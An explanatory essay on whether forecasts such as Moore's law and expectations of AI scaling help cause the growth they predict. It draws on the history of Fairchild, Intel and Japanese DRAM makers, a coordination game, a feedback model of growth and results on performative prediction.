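# Whether forecasts of growth in computing power and AI capability help bring that growth about

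## What is claimed, and which trends it concerns

A self-fulfilling expectation is a forecast that comes true partly because people acted on it. In computing, the usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Chip makers planned around it for decades, and several people close to the industry, including Gordon Moore, have said that this planning helped keep the law true. AI companies now invest because they expect more computing power to make models more capable. If expectations produced part of the growth in chip density, they may also be producing part of the growth in AI. Forecasters who extend past trends would want to know how large that part is.

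### Chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a small electronic switch that allows or blocks current through a material such as silicon. Researchers at Bell Laboratories invented it in 1947. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, describes how manufacturers then spent most of a decade learning to produce it reliably, when often only 20 to 30 per cent of the devices they made worked. Around the end of the 1950s, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor found ways to put several transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor, making an integrated circuit, or chip.

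Manufacturers make chips by projecting patterns of light onto a wafer, a thin slice of silicon that holds many copies of the same chip, and then cutting the wafer into individual chips. Finer patterns make smaller transistors, so more fit on each chip. A process generation, or node, is a version of this technology that makes smaller features than the one before. Moore (2006), in *Moore’s Law at 40*, puts the long-run pace at one new generation about every three years, each doubling the density of components.

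Moore was directing research at Fairchild when the magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of the business. His forecast, published in 1965, concerned the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. A chip with too few components wastes what the manufacturing process can do, and a chip with too many is faulty so often that the working copies become expensive. Moore plotted the lowest-cost number for the devices Fairchild had developed since 1959, saw that it had doubled every year, and extended the line for another decade. Ten doublings multiply the number by about a thousand, so he forecast a rise from sixty components to sixty thousand.

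The data stayed close to Moore's line, but in 1975 he revised his forecast. He attributed the growth to larger chips, finer dimensions and "cleverness", by which he meant removing wasted space between components. Cleverness had supplied nearly half of the progress, and the newest memory designs had no wasted space left to remove. So he forecast a doubling every two years. He expected the old rate to last five more years first, because Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a series of very dense memory chips. But radiation from the chips' own packaging made them lose data, so Intel dropped them, and the slower rate began at once.

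A version with a doubling every eighteen months also circulates. Schaller gives it as the 1975 revision, though Moore himself gave two years. Over a decade, doubling every year gives a factor of about 1,000, every eighteen months about 100, and every two years 32. The historian Cyrus Mody remarks in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* that people have continually reformulated the law to keep it accurate. A forecast that people revise whenever it stops matching the data will fit the data whether or not anyone acts on it. The long agreement between Moore's law and actual chips is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the law caused anything.

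### The AI trends

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program over a large body of data and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

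Expectations can affect training compute directly, because a company that expects more from it can buy more, as far as its money and the supply of chips and electricity allow. A scaling law describes the relation between compute and error. It doesn't predict how much compute anyone will buy, and confidence in the law doesn't change the relation, but that confidence can be a reason to buy compute. A time horizon depends on the compute, methods and data used to build the model, so expectations can change it only by first changing one of those.

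### Merton's prophecy

People now call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, a phrase coined by the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a prophecy that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in a new way that makes the false idea true. Merton's example is an imaginary bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money and the withdrawals ruin it. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no influence on its orbit. In a footnote he also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail.

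Merton's word "false" is a problem because there is often no settled fact before people act. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces it with "false or arbitrary" and asks whether the outcome would have been different had the people involved believed something else. He also requires that at least some of them misread the order of cause and effect. Merton's depositors think they have discovered that the bank is failing, when they are making it fail. British drivers, by contrast, know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so Biggs classes their habit as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

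Forecasts of growth fit neither definition neatly. Merton's bank would have survived for years without the rumour, so the rumour did all the damage. A forecast that chips would hold twice as many components in two years may have been partly true already, because smaller transistors were possible and profitable. Some growth would have happened anyway, and belief in the forecast might account for a tenth of the total or for half. The leading believers also understood the forecast's effect, since Moore himself said it was driving the industry. A self-fulfilling expectation is therefore broader than Merton's prophecy. It requires that a different forecast would have led to a different outcome, but the forecast may be partly right from the start and the believers may know what they are doing.

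### Three claims

Someone who calls Moore's law self-fulfilling may mean any of the following:

- Forecasts influence plans.
- Forecasts raise the rate of progress.
- Progress would stop without the belief.

The claims in this list run from weak to strong. They are easy to confuse, and an example from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) shows why they should be kept apart. MacKenzie writes that from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s there was rough agreement that supercomputers would become about ten times faster every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA 10, told him that he had set out to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert advised that better components would provide about a factor of four, so the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work at once.

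Here an expected rate clearly shaped a plan. It is harder to tell whether it sped up progress, because MacKenzie found that the same figure also held designers back. Everyone used the expected rate to judge which goals were realistic, and aiming higher raised both the risk of failure and the cost of the machine. Without that rate, some designers would have aimed lower and others perhaps higher.

### The main positions on Moore's law

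Moore's law is now commonly described as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick (2006) reports that academics and journalists alike regard it as the premier example of one, and finds such praise "curiously out of place". People who hold this view disagree with each other more than the shared phrase suggests.

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that belief in these trends fully explains them. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* he argues that the steady improvement "originates within the technology". His main evidence is that such curves begin before anyone has noticed them. The storage density of magnetic disks grew exponentially from 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. The inventor Ray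 Kurzweil found exponential growth in calculations per second per $1,000 going back to about 1900, through five kinds of machinery from electromechanical devices to chips. Kelly adds that belief cannot be enough, because investors' belief would then have produced the same improvement in solar panels and batteries, which had not happened when he wrote.

Mody summarises Kelly as holding that people can do little to speed the trend up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Kelly's own essay is milder, accepting that people plan by a curve once they know it and that this can affect the rate. He recounts that IBM held the growth of disk density to about 25 per cent a year for about 35 years, a comfortable pace for the owner of the patents. When smaller rivals began to improve faster, IBM ordered growth of 60 per cent a year.

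David Brock, a historian who edited a book for the law's fortieth anniversary, takes the other side. Moore's law, he wrote, "has not and will not happen of its own accord". According to IEEE Spectrum, he thinks the industry's leading institutions in effect legislated the law because they needed a common target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, with tools and materials from different firms. A change in one step forces changes in the steps before and after it, so firms must plan it long in advance, without seeing each other's research. With a shared date, each firm knows what to have ready. This is a coordination effect, in which firms whose products depend on each other gain from expecting the same thing at the same time. Brock gives much of the credit to the industry's roadmap, a published schedule of technical targets with dates. Agreement has limits even on this view, since,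 as Mody points out, firms would have neither the capital nor the incentive to go on if the economy broke down or the market for microprocessors vanished.

Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, did early work on how transistors would behave as they shrank. He emphasizes what individuals think possible. In remarks that Schaller quotes, he said Moore's law is "about human belief", and that when people believe in something they put energy behind it. Moore's observation gave Mead and others "permission to believe" that the shrinking could continue. Their calculations supported this, which gave more people permission to believe it. Eventually engineers would count on another couple of generations of chips without seeing how to get there. If the physics calculations had come out the other way, the belief might not have spread.

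For MacKenzie, a persistent technical trend is an institution, like money: it lasts in part because people expect it to last and build the expectation into their routines. Moore's law became self-fulfilling by guiding the technical and investment decisions of the people involved. He denies that belief is all there is to it, and his counterexample is the speed of airliners, which people in the 1960s widely expected to keep rising. It did not. (Kelly opens his essay with a neighbouring curve that did better. In 1953 the US Air Force charted the speed records of aircraft and read off that machines could reach orbital speed within four years, which is when Sputnik flew.)

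Schaller looks at customers. Programmers came to expect more memory and faster processors, so they wrote larger programs, which created demand for the next chips. Microsoft Word, for instance, grew from 27,000 lines of code in 1982 to about two million by the mid-1990s. Schaller calls his feedback hypothesis far from validated or disproved and draws no firm conclusion about causes, though people sometimes cite him as if he had established that the law is self-fulfilling.

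He takes the phrase from Moore, who said in 1996 that such a trend, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since everyone in the industry knows that a firm behind the trend will lose ground to its competitors. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes a later remark, that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Yet Moore also wrote that his law "is really about economics". A firm with an older process pays more per component and sells a slower product, whether or not anyone has predicted the trend.

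### What evidence each claim would need

A target, a budget or a designer's account shows that a forecast influenced plans if its numbers came from the expected trend. Insiders' testimony is good evidence of this influence but much weaker evidence for any stronger claim. Moore could report what he and his competitors were aiming at, but he could not observe how the industry would have developed if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

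Testing the claim that forecasts speed up progress means comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different forecast. Biggs describes three methods, in order of preference. The best is an experiment, but nobody can run one on a world industry. The second is a natural experiment, in which the belief is known in hindsight to have been false. For example, investors in Charles Ponzi's scheme after the First World War believed in an investment that could not generate any value, so the early investors' returns came from the later investors' belief. The third is to control statistically for earlier conditions, as studies of schools do when they ask whether teachers' expectations improve pupils' results beyond what past results predict. For chips and AI, the counterparts would be a false growth figure that was widely believed, a published target that changed while the engineering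 did not, or two similar technologies of which only one had a roadmap.

Such a comparison has to allow for the possibility that the answer is no, as IBM's 25 per cent a year shows. It also has to account for what forecasters already know. The last point on Moore's 1965 graph represented a device of about sixty components that already existed in Fairchild's laboratory. When a well-informed engineer predicts growth and growth follows, work in the laboratory may explain both the prediction and the growth.

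The claim that progress would stop without belief in the trend is the hardest to support. The evidence would have to be a case in which people lost faith in a trend and progress then ended, even though money, demand and technical possibilities all remained. People seldom lose faith without a reason, and that reason may be what ended the progress. Kelly's early curves count against the claim, because growth that nobody had noticed cannot have depended on a forecast of it. Disk drives fit this argument less well, since by Kelly's own account IBM was setting their pace. But the curves don't show whether growth went faster once the forecasts became known, so they are consistent with the view that Moore's law sped up progress in chips.

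## How a forecast can change investment, and when it cannot

A forecast that chips will improve can speed up the improvement only if it leads someone to act differently, such as by funding a project or ordering equipment earlier. This can happen in four main ways, each of which depends on certain conditions. If those conditions aren't met, the forecast may change nothing, or it may change spending without changing the technology.

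### Four mechanisms

Inside a firm, a forecast can become a target. Planners use the expected trend to work out what a product must achieve by its launch date to sell. Engineers then estimate how much of that they can reach with existing methods, and managers assign people and money to closing the gap. The designer of the ETA 10 supercomputer followed these steps to reach his tenfold target. Better components offered a fourfold gain, so he had a gap to close only because he aimed higher.

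Harro van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels. For instance, an engineer who suggests that a device could be twice as fast in three years is only describing a possibility. Once a manager puts the figure into a product plan, the engineer has to deliver it. If the firm then announces the plan, its suppliers and customers may build the figure into their own plans, which makes it harder for the firm to back out.

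Competition gives firms another reason to hurry. A firm that believes its rivals will keep up with the trend expects to lose sales if it is late, so it aims to be on time or a little early. Its rivals reason the same way and bring their own dates forward. This can happen even if no firm trusts the forecast, because managers who privately doubt it may still follow it if they think their rivals believe it. Van Lente uses the worldwide race for high-definition television to illustrate how the promise of technology works in Western culture at large. Racing firms also repeat each other's research, so doubling the spending may not double the progress.

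Makers of complementary goods, which are worth more together than apart, face the timing problem that Brock described. A toolmaker has no customers for a new tool until a chipmaker is ready to use it. Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click* gives the example of electric cars, which can be ready for the market before there are enough charging stations for most people to want one. A dated forecast helps because each supplier can work out when to start from its own lead time, the delay between deciding to invest and using what was built. If a toolmaker needs three years and a materials supplier needs two, the toolmaker can start a year earlier so that both finish together. The chip industry later published roadmaps for this purpose. In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip called this kind of shared expectation a "prospective structure", an outline that people fill in by acting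 on it.

A credible trend can also help firms raise money. A chip factory costs a great deal before it earns anything, so lenders and shareholders have to judge what its output will be worth years later. If they accept the trend, they will fund the factory based on expected sales. The new capacity adds to growth, which makes later investors more likely to believe in the trend. This probably matters most for young firms, since established ones may be able to pay out of their profits. But funding can only provide what money can buy, and some of it may go into capacity that nobody turns out to want.

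### How much belief two firms need

A small game shows when a shared forecast can help firms that depend on each other. A toolmaker and a chipmaker each decide whether to invest in a new process generation, without knowing what the other will do. Their gains and losses, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | Chipmaker invests | Chipmaker waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Toolmaker invests** | Both gain 4 | Toolmaker loses 3, chipmaker gets 0 |
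| **Toolmaker waits** | Toolmaker gets 0, chipmaker loses 3 | Both get 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change on its own. If the firms don't choose at random, this game has two equilibria: both invest, or both wait. Both firms would be better off if both invested, but a firm that expects the other to wait does better by waiting too.

Suppose the toolmaker thinks the chipmaker will invest with probability *p*. The toolmaker's expected gain from investing is 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 3, which is positive when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The same holds for the chipmaker. A forecast therefore changes the firms' decisions if it raises the probability each assigns to the other investing from below 3/7 to above it. An increase from 40 to 45 per cent would be enough, even though a larger increase from 10 to 40 per cent would not.

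Some firms would invest without the forecast. A toolmaker that thinks the chipmaker is as likely as not to invest already expects to gain 0.5 by investing. If investing alone cost 6 instead of 3, the same toolmaker would wait, because it would need to think the chipmaker more than 60 per cent likely to invest. Shared forecasts should therefore matter more in industries where investing alone is expensive.

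The forecast also has to be public. If the toolmaker reads it but thinks the chipmaker has not, the toolmaker has little reason to expect the chipmaker to invest. Even when both know the technology is worthwhile, each may prefer the other to go first. *Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), a survey of economic models, describes how firms may wait for more eager firms to move when a technology becomes more valuable as more firms adopt it. Moving early is less risky when every firm expects the others to meet the same date.

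So far we have assumed that the technology works whenever both firms invest. Suppose instead that it then works with a probability of only 0.4, and that a failure costs each investor 3. A toolmaker that is certain the chipmaker will invest expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, so it will wait. Any doubt about the chipmaker lowers the expected return further, so no belief about the other firm is enough to justify investing. Investing can pay only if the technology's chance of success is above 3/7, and even then the firms need more confidence in each other than when success was certain. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, each must think the other at least 86 per cent likely to invest.

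The two firms might still invest if they were mistaken about the technology. If a forecast persuaded both that success was 80 per cent likely, and each trusted the other to act on it, both would go ahead. Four times in ten they would produce a working technology that would not otherwise have existed, but on average they would lose money. Overconfidence can therefore lead to real progress, but it raises the true chance of success only if the investment funds research that finds a better method.

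### How much growth expectations can add

The game allows each firm only two choices, but growth can be faster or slower by degrees. A simple model describes how expectations might affect its rate:

growth = min(*L*, *a* + *kE*)

*E* is the growth that firms expect, in per cent a year, and *a* is the growth that would occur if everyone expected none. The feedback strength, *k*, is how many percentage points actual growth rises when expected growth rises by one percentage point. *L* is the technical limit on growth, set by physics or by the state of engineering knowledge. Expectations cannot change it in the period considered. Actual growth is the smaller of *L* and *a* + *kE*. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any industry.

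In an example where *a* = 10, *k* = 0.6 and *L* = 40, if firms expect growth of 20 per cent, they get 22 and will expect more next time. If they expect 30, they get 28 and will expect less. Expected and actual growth agree only at 25 per cent, because 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 25. If firms expect each year what they saw the year before, growth settles at that rate. If nobody expected any growth, it would still be 10 per cent, so 15 of the 25 points depend on expectations.

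Suppose that a new manufacturing method raises *a* from 10 to 15. Growth rises by 5 points at once. Firms see this and expect 5 points more, which adds another 3 points; those 3 points lead to another 1.8, and so on, until growth settles at 37.5 per cent, 12.5 points higher than before. In general, feedback multiplies a lasting change in *a* by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2.5 here. The full rise depends on firms' expectations as well as the new method, but those expectations are not a separate cause, because firms raised them only after the method had worked.

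A forecast with no new method behind it has less effect. Suppose growth is 25 per cent a year, and a respected forecaster persuades everyone to expect 35 per cent for a single year. Growth that year is 31 per cent. If firms then go back to expecting the growth they last saw, the next two years bring 28.6 and 27.2 per cent, and growth fades back to 25. The extra growth still leaves chip density, or whatever else is growing, permanently about an eighth higher than it would have been. To hold growth at 31 per cent, however, the forecaster would have to persuade firms to expect 35 per cent every year, even though growth fell 4 points short every time.

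Economists and computer scientists use similar formulas for other forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which an expert announces the probability of an event, and the true probability then moves towards the announced one. The new probability is a weighted average of the two. If the true probability starts at 25 per cent, the expert announces 35 per cent, and the announcement has a weight of 0.6, the true probability becomes 31 per cent, as in the growth example. The paper associates a large weight on the announcement with self-fulfilling prophecies and gives inflation forecasts as an example.

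The technical limit can hide this feedback. With *a* = 20 and *k* still at 0.6, growth would settle at 50 per cent without the limit, but *L* holds it at 40. Growth will be 40 per cent whether firms expect 35 per cent or 60. Expectations still affect growth, which would be only 20 per cent if nobody expected any. But the effect would become visible only if expected growth fell below about 33 per cent, so someone who saw forecasts change above that level might conclude that expectations have no effect.

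A supply constraint, meaning a limit set by existing factories or power plants, can hide feedback in the same way, but investment can raise this kind of limit after a delay. High expectations may then have no effect on growth this year but increase it three years later, when the new factories open.

If *k* were above 1, each extra point of expected growth would produce more than a point of actual growth. With *k* = 1.2 and *a* = 10, firms that expected 10 per cent would get 22, then 36.4, and in the third year they would reach the limit of 40. With the same *k* and *a* = −5, the industry would shrink if nobody expected growth. Firms that expected exactly 25 per cent would get it, but if they expected 26, growth would climb year by year to the limit, and if they expected 24, it would fall year by year. The outcome would therefore depend on what firms expected, as it does in the game with two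 firms.

A trend that stays steady for decades, well below any technical or supply limit, is therefore a sign that *k* is below 1, at least for expectations close to the trend. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) states this condition in general form. If the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does, the world "dampens" the forecast's influence, and exactly one forecast would come true if it were made.

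### Buyers who wait

All four mechanisms make *k* larger, because they lead people who expect more growth to invest more. Buyers who expect a much better machine next year may instead put off buying this year's.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in 1976, in an essay he later republished as a chapter, *On technological expectations* (1983). Economists wanted to know why firms are often slow to adopt technologies that seem better, and Rosenberg thought they had neglected firms' expectations about future innovation. Waiting can make good sense for a buyer who expects a technology to improve, even if it looks irrational to someone who assumes the technology will stay as it is.

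Suppose a firm can afford one new machine in the next four years. This year's model would save it $30,000 a year, or $120,000 over the four years. Next year's model will cost the same and save more each year, but the firm would have it for only three years. If it saves 20 per cent more a year, the total will be $108,000, and the firm should buy now. If it saves 40 per cent more, the total will be $126,000, and the firm should wait. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the expected improvement is more than a third.

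Paul David argues in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that government efforts to speed up innovation among machinery makers can delay the use of new technology, because they lead customers to expect that whatever they buy will soon be obsolete. He adds that firms have less reason to bear the cost of adopting early if they expect everyone else to adopt soon as well.

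Some evidence suggests that buyers behave this way. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modeled firms that expect the best current technology to improve, tested the model's predictions on data, and found support for Rosenberg's argument. But waiting is not always best. Cabral and Dezső (2006) consider a buyer choosing between two competing designs, each owned by a different seller and improving at an uncertain pace. In their model, the buyer takes the leading design as soon as it offers a positive return, rather than waiting to see which improves faster, because competition between the sellers would leave nothing to gain from the delay.

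When buyers do wait, producers have less revenue to spend on the next generation. In the feedback model, this lowers *k*. If producers' behaviour alone gave *k* = 0.6 and waiting buyers reduced it by 0.2, growth in the original example would settle at about 17 per cent instead of 25. If buyers' delays outweighed all other effects, *k* would be negative, and a forecast of faster growth would slow growth.

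### Whether a public forecast can be correct

A published forecast can be right without luck even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper of the same year. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded roughly the opposite about economic forecasts in 1928.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome because nobody else hears them, from public ones, which can. They studied a market in which suppliers react to a price forecast. If the forecast price of grain is high, farmers will plant more and the actual price will be lower than the forecast. If the forecast is low, they will plant less and the price will be higher. As long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in planting, some forecast in between must come true even after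 farmers react to it. Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts, where voters may join the side that seems to be winning or rally to the one that seems to be losing.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain Simon's proof with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The outcome equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the outcome each forecast produces. If the curve has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal, and any point where they meet represents a forecast that comes true.

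The proof requires the outcome to be bounded, so that the line stays inside the square, and to respond continuously to the forecast, so that the line has no breaks. The growth model meets both conditions, and in the original example the forecast that comes true is 25 per cent.

A sudden change in behaviour can break the second condition. Suppose that growth will be 35 per cent if the forecast is 30 or less, but that any higher forecast makes buyers wait for better machines, which cuts growth to 20. Every forecast is then wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think continuous reactions don't fit what we know of social life and that the result rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically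 correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may choose at random between forecasts can always be right on average, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people react. In the example, the forecaster could announce 30 per cent two times out of three and 30.1 per cent the rest of the time. Growth would then average 30 per cent, in line with the forecasts, but each year's forecast would be off by 5 or 10 percentage points. Perdomo points out that forecasts which meet this standard can be nearly useless.

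Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how the whole market works, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. In the growth model, the correct forecast depends on how far firms believe it. If growth was 31 per cent last year and firms fully believe the forecaster, the correct forecast for this year is 25 per cent. If they instead expect growth halfway between the forecast and last year's figure, the correct forecast is 27.6 per cent.

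Palacio-Vera also divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. The toolmaker and the chipmaker are trackers. An observer who says nothing may be unable to predict whether they will invest, since either equilibrium is possible. But if the observer announces that both will invest, and both firms believe it, they will. A correct public forecast about trackers may therefore be possible even when a correct private one is not, and the forecaster's main problem is being believed. A chipmaker that cancels a factory because it expects its competitors to build too many is acting as a hermit, and a forecast of rapid expansion may discourage it from building.

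These results also mean that a good forecasting record cannot by itself show whether the forecasts influenced the outcome. In the original example, a forecaster who publishes 25 per cent is exactly right every year, although 15 of the 25 points depend on people expecting growth. As Perdomo observes, someone who looked only at such forecasts and their outcomes might believe that the forecasts had no influence.

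## Moore's law at Fairchild, Intel and their Japanese rivals, 1965 to 1991

We cannot tell from a forecast's accuracy whether it influenced anything, so we have to look at what firms did with it. Moore's law is a good case for this because Gordon Moore ran Fairchild's research laboratory and then Intel, and could use his forecast at both.

### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, began with the cost of each component, which falls as more are put on a chip, then rises once too many chips are faulty. For example, if every chip costs $10 to make, the cost of the faulty ones has to be spread over those that work. With 10 components per chip and 90 per cent of chips working, each usable component costs $1.11. With 50 components and 60 per cent working, it costs 33 cents. With 100 components and only 20 per cent working, the cost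 rises to 50 cents. A graph of cost per component against the number of components on a chip is therefore U-shaped, and Moore was forecasting where its lowest point would be.

In 1965 Gordon Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest when a chip held about 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. He got the 1975 figure by extending a line through five data points, a line he had first drawn in an internal Fairchild paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The first point was a single transistor in 1959, and doubling from one component every year until 1975 gives 65,536.

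In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that many customers at the time still wanted to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. He wanted to persuade them that integrated circuits had a future and did not expect his figure to be precise.

Moore had reasons to think a chip with 65,000 components was achievable. With the precision manufacturers already had, that many components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, and nothing fundamental prevented every chip from working. Only engineering effort was needed, and firms would put in as much as they expected to be profitable. In the growth model, the technical limit was well above the trend, so expectations could change the rate of growth.

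The most complex chip on the market in 1975 held 32,000 components, half as many as forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* therefore counts nine doublings in the decade instead of ten.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then worked out where the growth had come from. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these give a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which had little left to give. (He was dividing up the 65,000 components that his line gave for 1975. The 32,000 on the real chip leave a factor of only 50.)

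Without the contribution of cleverness, the increase was 640-fold in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months, slightly faster than the doubling every two years that Moore forecast. In 1995, he found that growth since 1975 had followed the rate implied by chip area and line width. The contribution of finer lines had stayed on almost the same curve for 35 years.

Moore changed his headline rate in 1975, but the pace at which lines shrank did not change, which is some evidence against a strong effect of the published forecast. His forecast of a few more years of yearly doubling also failed to keep the old rate going once Intel had dropped its dense memory chips, although, as Mollick points out, an article in *Science* still relied on it in 1978. However, engineers working on finer lines may have had their own expectations about line widths, which Moore had not revised.

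### How Moore's own firms used the forecast

The forecast had more influence inside the firms that Moore helped to run. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell his firms' chips and beat their competitors. Lécuyer draws on Moore's papers and on interviews with people from the industry.

A forecast like Moore's law can drive innovation because designers can use it to estimate how many transistors the factory will be able to fit on a chip by the time the chip goes on sale. If they design for what the factory can make today, a competitor's chip may do more, but if they plan for too many transistors, too few chips will work.

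If Lécuyer is right, the forecast influenced plans at both firms, but it is harder to show that it made their chips improve faster. By the early 1980s Japanese firms were taking the memory market from American ones, which gave Intel a reason to hurry regardless of what it believed about the trend. Even if Intel's chips clearly began to improve faster, either the forecast or Japanese competition could explain it.

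Intel could not keep to the trend alone, because it depended on other firms to develop the materials and machines. Lécuyer says this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily across the industry, and he credits them with establishing the national roadmap in 1992. He also argues that their pursuit of the law helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. But Intel could have gained from setting the pace even if the industry as a whole moved no faster.

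### Other firms and the Japanese case

Outside Moore's own firms, the law's early influence may have been weak. Moore told Mollick in 2005 that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around" his 1975 forecast. He was speaking from memory, and his remark fits poorly with Lécuyer's account of the law as a tool for Moore's own firms, unless Moore was thinking of other companies. Japanese firms caught up with American firms in memory chips and then overtook them. Mollick attributes their early success mostly to higher-quality chips, a captive home market and a different business environment, and doesn't include belief in Moore's forecast in his explanation.

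If Japanese firms did keep up without relying on Moore's forecast, then progress did not require belief in that forecast. An industry might still need some shared target. In the game between the toolmaker and the chipmaker, each firm needs to expect the other to invest at the same time, but it doesn't matter where they got the date. The release schedule for memory chips could provide such a target. Mollick writes that the industry typically brought out memory chips with four times the capacity every two to three years, so a firm could plan for the next generation without having heard of Moore. Quadrupling every three years is the same as doubling every eighteen months, the rate in the popular version of Moore's law, which no author Mollick spoke to could trace to its source.

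A sceptic could answer that the targets followed the technology. If better manufacturing and growing demand would have produced roughly this pace anyway, American and Japanese firms would have arrived at similar rates whatever targets they used. A firm that kept up without a target would help decide between these explanations, but it would be hard to identify, because a firm that only tries to match its competitors may be following their targets indirectly. If Intel plans by Moore's law and a rival plans to match Intel, the law affects the rival's plans too.

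### A tidier trend than the real one

Moore's law reached a wide audience in 1977, when Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, wrote about it in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Mollick argues that these articles made the past look more regular than it had been. Noyce reused Moore's 1975 graph, which shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore wanted the graph to show the most complex chips that manufacturers could make economically, and he explained in 1979 that it was difficult to identify products from those years that came close to that limit. He left out the chips that fell short. Noyce labelled the graph as circuit complexity against time of introduction, so readers could take it for a record of chips in general. Mollick could not find exact counts for the missing years, but he concludes from Moore's explanation that the chips would have fallen below the line.

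Mollick also argues that "Moore's law" is a series of successive laws. The 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. By the early 1980s people understood the law as describing the density of memory chips, and they later applied it to processor speed as well. By his dating, the first version held until 1966, the second from about 1968 to 1976, and the third for almost two decades.

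To measure this last version, Mollick fitted an exponential curve to 43 memory chips from five generations, sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. He found that the number of transistors per square millimetre grew by 31 per cent a year, and gave the doubling time as about 26 months. (The two figures roughly agree if the growth compounds continuously. If the number rose by 31 per cent from one year to the next, it would double in about 31 months.) The curve explained 76 per cent of the variation between the chips.

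Mollick's figure of 26 months is for density, which leaves out growth in chip size, so it is not directly comparable with Moore's two years. Moore found in 1995 that chip area had kept growing only slightly more slowly than before. If we include that growth, the number of transistors on a memory chip doubled about every year and a half, which agrees with a fourfold increase every three years.

A curve can fit this well whether belief or technology sets the pace. The change from short-lived versions of the law to a steady one is more informative, but it has several possible causes. It came around the time Noyce was popularising the law, the industry was settling on a few standard products and manufacturing processes, and Japanese firms were entering the market. Mollick thinks this foreign competition played a critical part.

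### The race for the 64K memory chip

His main example is dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, which holds a computer's working data in many identical cells. Three American firms introduced the 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, in 1976. Two Japanese firms followed in 1977, using American designs. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five electronics companies together in a research programme that ran from 1976 to 1979. The government contributed a quarter of a billion dollars, 40 per cent of the cost.

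Most American firms used the next generation, the 64K chip, to try out new methods they would need for the 256K chip, and those methods caused unforeseen problems. The Japanese firms improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

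According to Mollick, races like this one kept the industry on the Moore's law curve. The cost of making a memory chip fell rapidly as output rose, so the first firms to sell a new generation could soon cut their prices. Latecomers had to match those prices while their own costs were still high. A firm that fell behind the curve therefore lost sales, but a firm that tried to get ahead of it might also lose sales if its new methods delayed the product. This would explain why competition kept the pace steady as well as fast.

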